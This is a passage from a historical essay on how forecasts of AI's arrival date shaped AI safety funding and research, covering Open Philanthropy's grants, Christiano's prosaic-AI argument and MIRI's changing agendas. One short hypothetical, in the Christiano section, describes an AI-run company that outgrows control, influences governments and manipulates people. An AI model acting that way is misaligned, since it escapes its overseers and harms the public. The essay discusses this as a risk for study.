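Cotton-Barratt also considered how people would err without a model to correct them. They like concrete problems close at hand, which could lead them to overinvest in early arrival. But they also hate looking silly. If someone in 2015 reasonably gave early arrival a 1% chance and it didn't happen, hindsight would usually make the chance look close to zero and 20 years of preparation look wasted. He thought the fear of looking silly was the stronger influence and that the field should therefore seek more work that assumes early arrival.

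But he also worried that such work could become so prominent that it conveyed confidence in an early date. The field could then look foolish when AI failed to arrive on schedule, which would make it harder to get attention for late arrival, the more likely case. He thought people could guard against this but did not explain how.

Even a small loss of trust could make a loud campaign harmful overall. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI has an 18% probability of coming early and an 82% probability of coming late. If the campaign raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points in the early case and lowers it in the late case, it does net harm when the late-case loss exceeds about 0.44 points (0.18 × 2 ÷ 0.82). If the two cases were equally likely, the loss would have to exceed 2 points.

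In 2023, when well-known AI scientists and company heads publicly warned of extinction, some people who shared their concern thought the warnings might have succeeded too soon. They feared that by 2028 AI would have brought many benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, which would embarrass the politicians who had spoken up and make the warnings look foolish just as the most dangerous years began. They advised campaigners to say plainly that advanced AI might be more than a decade away, and to cooperate with researchers who studied AI's present harms. One reply was that AI would keep doing impressive things even if the worst was 20 or 30 years off, so few people would think the alarm had been false. Rapid progress since then supports this reply so far, but impressive systems that seem harmless could also make people less willing to believe in the danger.

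If a disaster would cost 100 times as much as preparing for it, preparation is worthwhile at any probability above 1%, so warnings about such disasters can be reasonable even if nearly all of them are followed by no disaster. But the public hears a probability as a prediction. Ord gave the example of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to match top experts, but gave only a 27% chance that it would do so by then. Many newspapers had reported the scenario as a firm prediction, so Ord expected some people to dismiss the whole field once 2027 had passed. He advised communicating a range of dates and avoiding statements that would discredit the field if AI came late.

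In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the AI critic Gary Marcus argued that warnings of imminent, all-powerful AI had already done harm by making AI companies more powerful than they deserved to be and drowning out calmer forecasts. This causal claim is hard to check, since the companies' products would have attracted money and attention anyway. Marcus also wanted much more safety work, and thought that even 10 to 20 years was not a lot of time. The harms he described come from public campaigns, while a researcher who quietly studies how to make existing systems safer risks little more than their own reputation.

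### A researcher with two dates in mind

A researcher might think advanced AI has a 10% chance of arriving in 5 years, a 60% chance of arriving in 30, and a 30% chance of arriving much later or never. The researcher can spend the next year on work that helps only in the 5-year case or on work that helps only in the 30-year case.

If the field has 50 people and grows by 10% a year, it will do about 305 researcher-years of work in 5 years and about 8,225 in 30. Under the logarithmic rule, the early project's value is proportional to 0.10/305 and the late project's to 0.60/8,225. The early project is therefore worth about 4.5 times as much as the late one, even though late arrival is six times as likely. The table changes one assumption at a time.

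| Changed assumption | Value of early project ÷ late project | When the late project wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | |
| A saved future is worth 1.5 times as much if AI comes late | 3.0 | The factor exceeds 4.5 |
| The early project has a 50% chance of finishing in time | 2.2 | The chance is below 22% |
| A last-minute rush adds 3,000 researcher-years in both cases | 0.57 | The rush exceeds about 1,300 |
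| The late project is recruiting, and one year becomes 5.8 | 0.77 | One year becomes more than 4.5 |
| The chance of success is 2% if AI comes early and 40% if late | 0.37 | The early chance is below about 6% |

Neither the value of the saved future nor an even chance of missing the deadline would change this researcher's mind on its own. Together they reduce the early project's advantage to a factor of 1.5, so someone who is twice as good at the late project should choose the late one. Any one of three other conditions can reverse the choice by itself: a rush of other workers, a recruiting project that grows well, or an early case that is nearly hopeless. The figure of 5.8 is the earlier estimate of what a year of recruiting yields over 30 years after ordinary losses.

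The 30% that the researcher set aside could matter just as much. Suppose it is the chance that advanced AI arrives in 15 years, by which time the field will have done about 1,590 researcher-years of work. If the late project also helps in that case, the early project's advantage falls from 4.5 to about 1.25. If the early project helps instead, its advantage rises to about 7. Research on present systems and a good training programme might both still apply after 15 years, so the researcher has to judge which would remain more useful.

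Multiplier also distinguishes flexible training, such as a master's degree, from research designed for late arrival. Both lose value because more people will be working on the problem by then, but the research loses more because it depends on guesses about AI development in a very different world. This researcher would need a much stronger reason to spend the year on the details of AI 30 years away than on skills that would be useful for many possible arrival dates.

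## How Open Philanthropy used a 20-year window

In 2016 Open Philanthropy already funded causes such as criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, so before choosing projects it had to decide how much weight to give an uncertain arrival date for advanced AI. Karnofsky wanted to make AI a major priority as well, and on 6 May he published the timeline estimate behind that plan.

### The estimate of May 2016

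Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, "with moderate robustness", and at least a 1% chance "with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would yield an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would yield at least 1%. He also thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than 100 years away.

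He also gave examples of what would count. One was AI that could do everything human scientists do to develop a technology that then transforms society. Another was AI that could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would also count if they caused a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

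Many readers still pictured a smaller change than Open Philanthropy meant. In a later note, it explained that the change would be much larger than those brought by the Black Death or the two world wars, judged by six measures of human power and well-being. Developments in AI only had to make this change more or less inevitable within the 20 years, not complete it, just as the effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been inevitable by 1810.

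Karnofsky had been skeptical of AI risk for years. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled first hearing about it in 2007. Almost no AI experts endorsed the concern, so he assumed they had strong arguments against it. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked on machine learning and learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. He then expected AI researchers to ignore or attack *Superintelligence*, and was surprised when Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. During 2015 he also changed his mind significantly about how soon transformative AI might arrive.

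Expert surveys were consistent with his estimate, but he gave more weight to long discussions with three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. The timeline depended heavily on whether AI would advance through many specialised insights or a few general ones. Twenty years might be enough if the same few methods can learn to read papers, choose questions and design experiments, but it is a short time if each task needs a different kind of program.

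Recent results gave some support to the second view. Between 2010 and 2015, the error rate of the best program in a well-known image recognition contest fell from 28.2% to 3.6%. A trained person's error rate was 5.1%. Most of the gain came after researchers adopted deep learning, which fits very complex models to large amounts of data. The same approach was improving speech recognition and game playing. Karnofsky saw a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning would be enough for transformative AI.

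The advisers listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do and researchers had not yet reproduced. Open Philanthropy invited three other early-career researchers to a meeting, and the six of them kept refining the list. It did not look especially long, some of the problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where it is easy to name several hard steps, some involving slow experiments and regulatory approval. The group's combined views implied at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would arrive within 20 years.

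Karnofsky acknowledged that a list of remaining problems cannot include those nobody has thought of, so the list's length is weak evidence that little remains to be done. Still, the success of the transformer has supported the view that a few general methods would accomplish a lot.

Karnofsky also named findings that would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list, more doubtful advisers or a much later 10% date in the surveys. To check his judgment, he compared the estimate with forecasts he might have found about equally likely before investigating. He gave a chance of 5% or less to stem-cell meat competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same to a drug that worked extremely well against many kinds of cancer.

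### From a probability to a priority

Karnofsky argued in a second post that month that philanthropists should treat even a 20-year window as urgent. Foundations are well suited to projects that are unlikely to succeed and slow to pay off, and many of their past successes took a very long time, especially those that came from helping organisations and fields grow. A field that needs 15 years to mature would have to start by 2021 to be ready for 2036.

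Open Philanthropy used the 10% as a discount when it compared AI with other causes. It had considered American policy reforms that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought the stakes of transformative AI were so much higher that they more than made up for there being only a 10% chance that the work would matter within 20 years. Other things being equal, AI comes out ahead at a 10% chance if its stakes are more than ten times as large, and at a 1% chance if they are more than a hundred times as large.

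Someone who thinks AI could decide the future of humanity might accept even the hundredfold figure, which suggests that the argument did not need a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Karnofsky partly agreed. If he had thought the chance was negligible, he would still have made AI a focus area, but at a lower priority than he planned for 2016.

The 10% estimate also helped Karnofsky address a worry about his own reasoning. He had earlier argued against "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger demands money in return for a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the money. A funder who accepts such arguments can end up paying for almost anything. Karnofsky thought AI was different because his probability came from a long investigation and was high enough for him to tell apart from a lower one.

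At first, Open Philanthropy prioritized AI mainly by giving it staff time. Few projects were ready for large grants, and the organization was shorter of people than of money. Karnofsky planned to give AI more senior staff time that year than any other cause, and to formally review the decision after about a year. He did not want to bet on a particular date or kind of AI, so he preferred work that would probably be useful in many situations. Above all, he wanted more people with strong technical backgrounds to think about the risks.

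### Daniel Dewey's criterion

Open Philanthropy put Daniel Dewey, formerly of FHI, in charge of its grants on AI risk. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk about the programme's first year, Dewey (2017) estimated the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%. He named the year so that the organisation would not still be saying "20 years" as time passed.

Dewey said that Open Philanthropy increasingly believed it could make the biggest difference if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can, arrived soon. A major criterion for its work was therefore whether the work would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years. This criterion rules out work that would become useful only after 2036, but using it does not require believing that early arrival is likely.

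Dewey explained the strategy by describing two possible worlds. In one, transformative AI arrives somewhat by surprise, and few people have spent much of their careers thinking about it. In the other, experts on the problem have worked together and criticised one another's ideas for years. He thought good outcomes were much more likely in the second world, so he wanted to build the fields that the first one lacked. He did not expect to be able to slow AI down, because society was putting too much money and pressure behind it.

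Cotton-Barratt's two models lead to different conclusions about this strategy. With a 10% chance of early arrival, the direct-work model still favours work aimed at early arrival if the other Oxford medians hold, while the growth model favours work aimed at late arrival. Dewey's emphasis on short timelines fits the direct-work model, although he chose field-building, which the growth model describes better.

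He reconciled the two by choosing a kind of field-building that works quickly. Building a field brings benefits over several decades, he said, but it is also among the best ways to have experts ready if AI comes early. Doctoral students in machine learning already have many of the necessary skills, so a funder only has to get them working on safety as soon as possible. A student funded for five years from 2018 would do research throughout and finish in 2023, 13 years before 2036. A 12-year-old who became interested in AI safety in 2017 might not finish a doctorate until 2032, at age 27.

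This answer works well if AI is 10 or 20 years away. A fellowship that began in 2018 would have achieved very little if AI had arrived in 2020, but the criterion does not distinguish between arrival in 2020 and in 2036. The answer also depends on finding people who are nearly ready. Dewey could find them for technical research, but he said Open Philanthropy was not sure how to build a field to study how governments and companies would respond to AI. No academic discipline combined geopolitics, the history of technology and a working knowledge of machine learning. Dewey was making scattered, experimental grants to see who would do good work.

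Another of Dewey's reasons for building fields was that their growth can be measured. A funder can't compare how the future would go with and without a grant, but can count researchers and papers. The funder can therefore notice when a grant attracts nobody, though a growing field may still be working on the wrong questions.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy's first large grant to an academic centre went to Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. In August 2016 it recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a new centre at the University of California, Berkeley (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), the centre would give interested researchers a place to learn about safety and perhaps make it their career, and would help establish the subject within machine learning. Open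 Philanthropy's study of earlier philanthropists suggested that successful efforts to build a field very often included new academic centres.

With the grant, the staff recorded a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of their technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. This forecast was modest, since Russell expected to be able to spend $1.5 million to $2 million in the first year alone. The centre evidently satisfied its funder, as Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists a renewal of $11,955,246 over a further five years, more than twice the original sum.

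In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million over four years for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, with $1.6 million for Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues and $800,000 for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. The main reason given in Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) is that many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time in Bengio's laboratory before moving elsewhere, so safety work there could influence the wider field. Some of Open Philanthropy's advisers had reservations about parts of Bengio's research plan, but Open Philanthropy left him free to change it. It also said it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on work it did not find promising.

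The fellowship for doctoral students that Dewey had announced in his talk began in 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) gives the cost of the first class as about $1,245,000 over five years. Open Philanthropy chose seven fellows from more than 180 applicants. They included Aditi Raghunathan, who wanted to make machine learning systems provably reliable, and Noam Brown, who had helped create the first program to beat top players at no-limit poker. The fellows could choose the research they thought would do the most good, and were to meet once or twice a year. For the next class, Open Philanthropy chose eight people from more than 175 applicants (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, 2019).

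Open Philanthropy's staff had strong reservations about MIRI's research and found its technical quality hard to judge, but they still gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. Their doubts had eased a little by 2017, when they increased the support to $3.75 million over three years.

By far the largest grant, $30 million over three years, went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit company, in March 2017. It gave Karnofsky a seat on the board, where he and one other member would oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained the unusual size partly by how soon transformative AI might arrive. It argued that AI would be disproportionately important as a cause if transformative AI came within 20 years or sooner, and that OpenAI would then quite likely have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Of the organisations Open Philanthropy knew well, only OpenAI and DeepMind were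 trying to build transformative AI while also advancing the field and employing top researchers.

The case for taking a board seat at OpenAI depended heavily on the assumed date. If transformative AI was 50 years away, the eventual leading company might not exist yet, and the seat would probably be worth little. Open Philanthropy added that it could not plan well for more than ten years ahead, and that a close partnership would help it react to whatever happened.

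| Recipient | Date | Amount | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's centre, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5.56 million | 5 | $1.11 million |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million | 3 | $10 million |
| Montreal institute | July 2017 | $2.4 million | 4 | $0.6 million |
| MIRI, renewal | 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 | $1.25 million |
| Fellowship, first class | May 2018 | $1.25 million | 5 | $0.25 million |
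| Fellowship, second class | May 2019 | $2.33 million | 5 | $0.47 million |

The OpenAI grant is almost twice the other five combined and accounts for most of AI's share of the 2017 budget. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* about $40 million for AI risk, $20 million each for criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, and $15 million for biosecurity. Without the OpenAI grant, the AI total would have been about $10 million, the smallest of the four. So the priority Karnofsky announced in 2016 had changed how his staff spent their time more than it had changed their ordinary grants.

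### Whether the board seat was worth $30 million

At $10 million a year, the grant to OpenAI was about as large as AI Impacts' forecast of the whole AI safety field's spending in 2017, though most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable. At the first class's cost per fellow, the full $30 million would have supported about 170 doctoral students, nearly as many as applied for the fellowship in 2018. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Open Philanthropy had plenty of money and chose few fellows for other reasons, but it gives a sense of how much Open Philanthropy expected from the partnership.

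Soon after the announcement, Hoffman (2017) questioned the price of the board seat in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. The discussion of the post raised the possibility that the money was really for a safety programme that internal politics made hard to fund. One participant replied that this would make Open Philanthropy's explanation a gross misrepresentation, because Open Philanthropy had said the benefits would come mainly from the partnership, not the funding.

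The forecast behind the grant was partly right, since OpenAI became one of the most influential AI companies. It is much less clear what the board seat achieved. In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter also noted that it is hard to show what difference any board member makes.

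Some people think OpenAI has done more harm than good, and blame the grant for helping it. The commenter thought people were wrong to suppose that OpenAI might not have existed without Open Philanthropy. The size of the grant supports that view, because OpenAI's founders and backers had already committed $1 billion, and the $30 million grant was 3% of that. An influential funder's approval may have helped OpenAI in other ways, but those are no easier to measure than Karnofsky's influence on the board.

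### Objections to the estimate and the plan

Nobody outside Open Philanthropy could check most of the evidence for the 10% estimate. Karnofsky admitted that it came from many undocumented conversations, and he did not expect his post to convince readers. They would have to become experts, or build their own trusting relationships with experts, to reach the same view of the core open problems. He could reasonably act on private evidence with a budget he helped control, but other donors who adopted his figure were mostly trusting his judgment of three people.

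Those three were also his close friends, whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. Karnofsky conceded that they were early in their careers and did not represent the field, but he thought it would be a mistake to discard good information because it came from friends. One of his reservations was the danger of an "echo chamber", so he and his colleagues asked 35 other AI researchers to talk, deliberately including likely critics. Of the 25 who agreed, about three-quarters were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. Most of the 25 seemed broadly supportive, and he met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. But most had spent little time on the subject, and a few well-known researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

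Karnofsky's friends probably did little to distort his forecast of when advanced AI would arrive, since the expert surveys, despite their weaknesses, reached a 10% chance earlier than his date of 2036. His friends were more likely to have influenced his views on how dangerous AI was and which organisations deserved money, since the surveys covered those questions much less.

The OpenAI grant made the problem worse. By March 2017 Amodei and Paul Christiano, both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, worked at OpenAI. One of the people whose judgment supported the 20-year estimate therefore worked for the organisation that gained most from it. Open Philanthropy disclosed that both men lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The conflict of interest remained even though Open Philanthropy consulted other AI laboratories and safety groups before the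 grant and its disclosure let readers judge for themselves.

Karnofsky's biggest reservation had long been about tractability, or whether extra money could achieve anything. In his case for the cause, he wrote that work on a poorly understood technology that might be many decades away "could easily be futile". He replied to this concern partly by saying that he had changed his mind about the value of early technical research. He also pointed out that building institutions is always slow, and that Open Philanthropy already accepted this in its work on immigration and economic policy.

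A year later, Dewey thought tractability was near the high end of what Open Philanthropy had expected, because he had found common ground with AI researchers more easily than he expected. That is evidence that money could attract people to the subject, but it would take much longer to find out whether those people could make AI safer.

Karnofsky also worried that publicity for AI risk could do harm by leading to exaggerated news stories, then to premature regulation, and then to hostility from AI researchers who opposed the regulation. He hoped to avoid this by staying close to leading researchers and by talking about AI's benefits as well. It was also possible that wealthy companies would do all the useful safety work themselves, making the grants unnecessary. Dewey reported in 2017 that other funders had not entered the field, despite the growing attention to AI.

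### The organisation's later verdict

In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025), the head of Open Philanthropy, quoted the 10% claim and called it and the related investment in field-building "very prescient". A single outcome cannot prove a 10% forecast right, and Berger was judging his own organisation. But the claim still looks reasonable as a minimum, because Ord's median date of 2038, given in 2026, implies that not much less than half of the probability falls before the 20-year window closes.

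Berger was much less satisfied with the spending on technical safety research. Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to it in 2024, but he thought the organisation should have expanded this work earlier and was now "playing catchup". It had struggled to hire senior people and was disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants. He also thought it had been too slow to notice that progress in AI was making such research more useful.

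This fits Hanson's claim that safety work gets easier once there are real systems to study. By 2024 researchers could test predictions about dangerous behaviour on capable language models, which they could not do in 2017. It also shows the risk of assuming the right moment will be obvious, since an organisation that had been planning for early arrival since 2016 still reacted late.

The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, no longer relies on a single 20-year window. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a team under Claire Zabel that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across different arrival dates.

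## How research groups chose agendas by expected date

Open Philanthropy used its 20-year window to decide which grants could help in time. Karnofsky pointed out that advanced AI is more likely to resemble current machine learning if it arrives soon. For researchers choosing what to study, an early date therefore favoured safety research on existing systems, while a late date left time to develop a theory that doesn't depend on any one method.

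The arrival date also limits how long a line of research can be. Suppose a general theory takes eight steps of two years each, and a safety method for existing systems takes three such steps. Researchers can finish only the method in ten years, but in 30 years they can finish both, and the theory may cover kinds of AI that the method does not.

By 2016 some researchers had an agenda based on existing systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five practical problems that can cause accidents in machine learning, such as harmful side effects. Amodei, Olah and their co-author Jacob Steinhardt were also the three researchers whose views had shaped Karnofsky's forecast.

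### Christiano's case for prosaic AI

Paul Christiano, another co-author, made a broader argument in a November 2016 essay. He used "prosaic" to describe AGI that people might build without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought such AGI should probably be the largest focus of research on alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what people want.

Christiano expected prosaic AGI to learn by reinforcement learning. Researchers knew how to train a program to maximise something they could measure, such as profit, but not how to train it to carry out human wishes. He imagined an automated company trained to make money. Its owners and the law could control it while it was weak. If it became much stronger, it could outcompete human organisations, influence governments and manipulate people, and nobody would have a ready way to make it serve even its shareholders.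 People could agree to use only weakened systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage.

He thought researchers could study this problem almost as well in 2016 as they could with the finished system. The solutions they were considering depended only weakly on details such as a network's design. Having that system might make them several times more efficient, but it would not give them the ideas they lacked.

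Christiano also gave an upper limit on the benefit of waiting when the details do matter. If each possible design needs a different solution, knowing the design in advance speeds up the work by at most 1 divided by the probability of the most likely design. With four equally likely designs, a researcher who picks one at random has a one in four chance of being right, so waiting to learn the design makes the work at most four times as productive. Ord's guess that early research was worth less than a tenth of later research therefore holds only if the most likely design has a probability below 10% or there are other reasons to wait.

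Neither of these points requires AI to arrive early, and neither does Christiano's expectation that alignment would raise similar difficulties even if AGI needed some new ideas. But he also took arrival dates into account. He guessed that, because of diminishing returns, an hour of alignment research was perhaps ten times as important if AI came within 15 years as if it came later. He also thought that an early AGI was much more likely to be prosaic.

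An invented example shows how these two claims combine. If there is a 10% chance of AGI within 15 years, a 50% chance that AGI arriving by then would be prosaic, and a 10% chance that later AGI would be, then the overall chance of prosaic AGI is 14%. If the early cases count ten times as much as the later ones, prosaic AGI accounts for 31% of the total importance. Someone who rejected the tenfold weighting would still have reason to study prosaic AI, but less reason to make it the field's largest focus.

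Christiano based the tenfold figure on simple rules of thumb, and a late influx of researchers would shrink both it and the similar estimate from Oxford. He also gave a better than 10% chance that people would build prosaic AGI, which now looks cautious. Today's language models are still built with neural networks, large amounts of data and reinforcement learning, although the transformer came after his essay.

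The strongest objection came from MIRI, where some researchers thought that nobody could make prosaic AGI safe and that people first needed to understand intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that this claim ruled out every possible solution, and that the arguments for it were not nearly rigorous enough to justify confidence. He also thought that proving it would be extremely valuable. If researchers knew they could not work out how to make prosaic AGI safe after building it, they would have to rely on agreements not to build it, and clear evidence might persuade AI researchers to take such agreements seriously.

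### One person's share

Christiano later moved to OpenAI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, he estimated what one extra person could achieve:

- Failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation.
- Much better understanding, from perhaps a thousand people working full-time for 20 years, might cut that loss to 5%.
- One more person could easily contribute a thousandth of the improvement.

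A thousandth of 5% is 1/20,000 of the expected value of the future. He called this a good deal. Even if we count only the 8 billion or so people alive today, that share would equal about 400,000 lives.

The figures are very rough. Christiano said he had made up the 10% and would give different numbers if asked again. He counted only cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that is not even trying to, so the estimate leaves out other dangers from AI. A thousandth is also the average share of a thousand people. If that many will work on the problem anyway, an extra person would contribute less than the average because of diminishing returns. If far fewer will, an extra person would contribute more.

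Christiano did not tie the estimate to an arrival date, though his figure of 20 years of work implies that AI takes at least that long. He thought the loss was probably greater than 10% if AI came soon. Fewer people would also have worked on the problem by then, so his reasoning suggests that an extra person matters more if AI comes soon, although that person would have fewer years to contribute.

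He was more optimistic than MIRI because he saw several separate chances for things to go well. There might be no serious problem, people might cope with it by trial and error, or they might refuse to build a system they knew to be dangerous. He also saw at least a one in three chance that researchers would solve the problem on paper in advance. In his experience, well-defined problems in computer science usually turn out to be either impossible or solvable within a few years or decades. He thought MIRI's researchers considered aligning prosaic AI probably impossible, and years of debate had not settled the disagreement.

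### MIRI's plans from 2014 to 2017

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote MIRI's first technical agenda in 2014. In its introduction, quoted in the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, they called it clear that, barring catastrophe, AI would one day match or exceed human intelligence. The agenda, known as agent foundations, concerned basic questions about reasoning, such as how a machine can reason about a world that is larger than itself and contains it, and how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. MIRI's researchers later made substantial progress on the second question with a method called logical induction. Such results, if correct, apply whatever code an AI runs on, which suits researchers who do not know when AI will arrive.

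In 2016 MIRI announced that half of its team would start on a second agenda, about advanced machine learning. Jessica Taylor and several colleagues wrote the agenda (Taylor 2016), which covered eight areas of research. They required that solutions still work on systems far more capable than existing ones, so a method that depends on the AI failing to discover some fact would not qualify.

The following spring, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now thought short timelines were more likely than they had before. They cited growing excitement and funding, AGI's new respectability as a research goal, and clearer signs of profit at the companies pursuing it. They also cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which rose from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the best within months, using existing methods. This lowered MIRI's estimate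 of how many major new ideas AI would need to rival people in other areas.

MIRI's researchers disagreed about when AGI would arrive, but on average they gave a moderately higher chance of AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. Their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built it by then. They also could not infer from AlphaGo how many new ideas were still needed. In a passage that MIRI quoted in its newsletter that October, Yudkowsky argued that after the next breakthrough people still wouldn't know how many more remained.

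MIRI said that expecting AGI sooner affected its strategy in two ways. If AGI came soon, fewer important newcomers would have time to enter the field, so existing companies and funders would have more influence. Open Philanthropy had used similar reasoning to justify its OpenAI grant a month earlier. MIRI also expected an early AGI to have more in common with current machine learning, and it had less time for research that would be slow to produce results.

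By MIRI's own account, shorter timelines made it move faster and more confidently in directions it was already taking for other reasons. Half the team had taken up machine learning the previous year, and the publication of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had led MIRI to spend less time on broad outreach and more on working with researchers it knew at the leading companies.

Several practical changes at MIRI accompanied or followed the new dates. Soares, its leader, handed over much of his management and communications work to do more research. MIRI was working with DeepMind on a project and looking for software engineers to build and test safety ideas quickly. It planned to spend $2.1 million to $2.5 million in 2017, compared with $1.75 million in 2016.

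MIRI's published forecasts suggested less of a shift toward machine learning. Each year, Soares scored the progress he expected from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). He gave 3 to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and only 1 to each of the two categories that contained most of the machine learning agenda. MIRI was putting more effort into exploratory work that it kept private, partly because publishing it might bring AGI closer and leave less time for safety research. Outsiders therefore could not tell from MIRI's papers how much its priorities had changed.

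### MIRI in a hurry

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) wrote that MIRI's view "implies that haste is essential". He and his colleagues were unsure how much time was left, and many were somewhat alarmed by the speed of progress in machine learning. They disagreed about dates, but many thought short timelines at least plausible.

Soares thought that even great progress on the reliability of existing systems would leave AGI of the same kind too opaque to align. Almost all machine learning uses gradient descent, which adjusts a system's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors and works even if nobody understands the result. Rather than make existing systems safer, MIRI wanted to find a different foundation, designed from the start so that people could see what the system was doing. Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas, but they expected most outsiders to see no practical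 use in the work.

Soares called the aim "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity, which confused him at ten as much as it had confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By 20 he could reason about it clearly, because later mathematicians had worked out the right concepts. He thought researchers were still confused in this way about concepts such as "optimization", and could not aim a powerful AI at a goal until they had better ones.

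| | Christiano, 2016 | MIRI, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | A significant chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, if prosaic AGI is possible | Short timelines at least plausible, but staff disagreed |
| Can people align AGI built on current principles? | Unknown, and very important to find out | Probably not, because it would be too opaque |
| Preferred research | Alignment methods for machine learning | New foundations that people can understand |

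Both therefore took seriously the possibility that advanced AI would arrive early, but they chose nearly opposite research. An expected date narrows the choice of research only for people who also have a view on whether current methods can be made safe.

MIRI's plan was weakest if advanced AI arrived early. Soares acknowledged that if deep learning was already close to AGI, most of the value of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. A new foundation would have to be ready, and companies would have to adopt it, before they built AGI on the old one. MIRI's choice makes most sense if AI arrives early enough to justify hurrying but late enough for a new approach to mature, or if its researchers were right that nothing else could work.

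The hurry also changed whom MIRI wanted to hire. Previously it could use only an unusual kind of mathematician, but Soares believed good engineers could now speed up the research. MIRI aimed to add ten research staff in 2018 and 2019, and had added two by its 2018 fundraiser.

Soares ruled out field-building as an aim. He valued it, but estimated that outreach made up a large majority of the research activity inspired by concern about AGI, and thought MIRI was better at working on the problem itself. He also expected the necessary insights to come in sequence, usually from small groups. Michael Faraday, for example, spent years on electrical experiments before James Clerk Maxwell expressed the results in a few equations that others could use. MIRI still did some field-building. It helped run workshops on AI risk for computer scientists and paid people to study machine learning for three months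 so that they could move into AI safety.

The same post announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to publish them. Soares wanted researchers to think freely, without worrying that their ideas might help someone build AGI sooner. He thought this danger was greater if AI was far off, because others would have more time to use the ideas to build more capable systems. MIRI was hurrying in case AI came early, but Soares was unsure about dates and did not want a policy that was safe only if it did.

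Soares expected MIRI's secrecy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and raise money. Secrecy is even more harmful in Cotton-Barratt's growth model, because work can't attract people who never see it. Soares accepted these drawbacks partly because few outsiders were using MIRI's published theories anyway.

In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy again, making its first objective an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In 2016 Christiano had said that people would have to rely on this kind of coordination if prosaic AGI proved impossible to align.

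### The Center for Applied Rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught people to think more clearly, had close ties to MIRI. Anna Salamon, who later became CFAR's president, sat on MIRI's board. In *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* (December 2016), Salamon announced that CFAR would aim its work at AI safety. CFAR had previously presented itself as neutral between causes such as poverty, animal welfare and AI safety.

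Salamon's main reason was that AI safety lacked good collective thinking more than it lacked supporters. Making AI safe was a research problem, and nobody yet had opinions that would solve it if others copied them. CFAR would therefore teach general thinking skills to people likely to affect the outcome, including effective altruists and machine learning students and researchers. It would keep running its general workshops, partly because it needed the income. Replying to Zolayvar (2016), in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, Salamon summed up the idea as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk".

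She did not give an arrival date, so any link to short timelines is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. Training machine learning students could help within a few years, which suits early arrival. But clear thinking is also the sort of flexible skill Ord recommended building while the danger was still distant. CFAR's announcement came four months before MIRI's revised dates, and the two organisations had people in common, but that does not show they shared a forecast.

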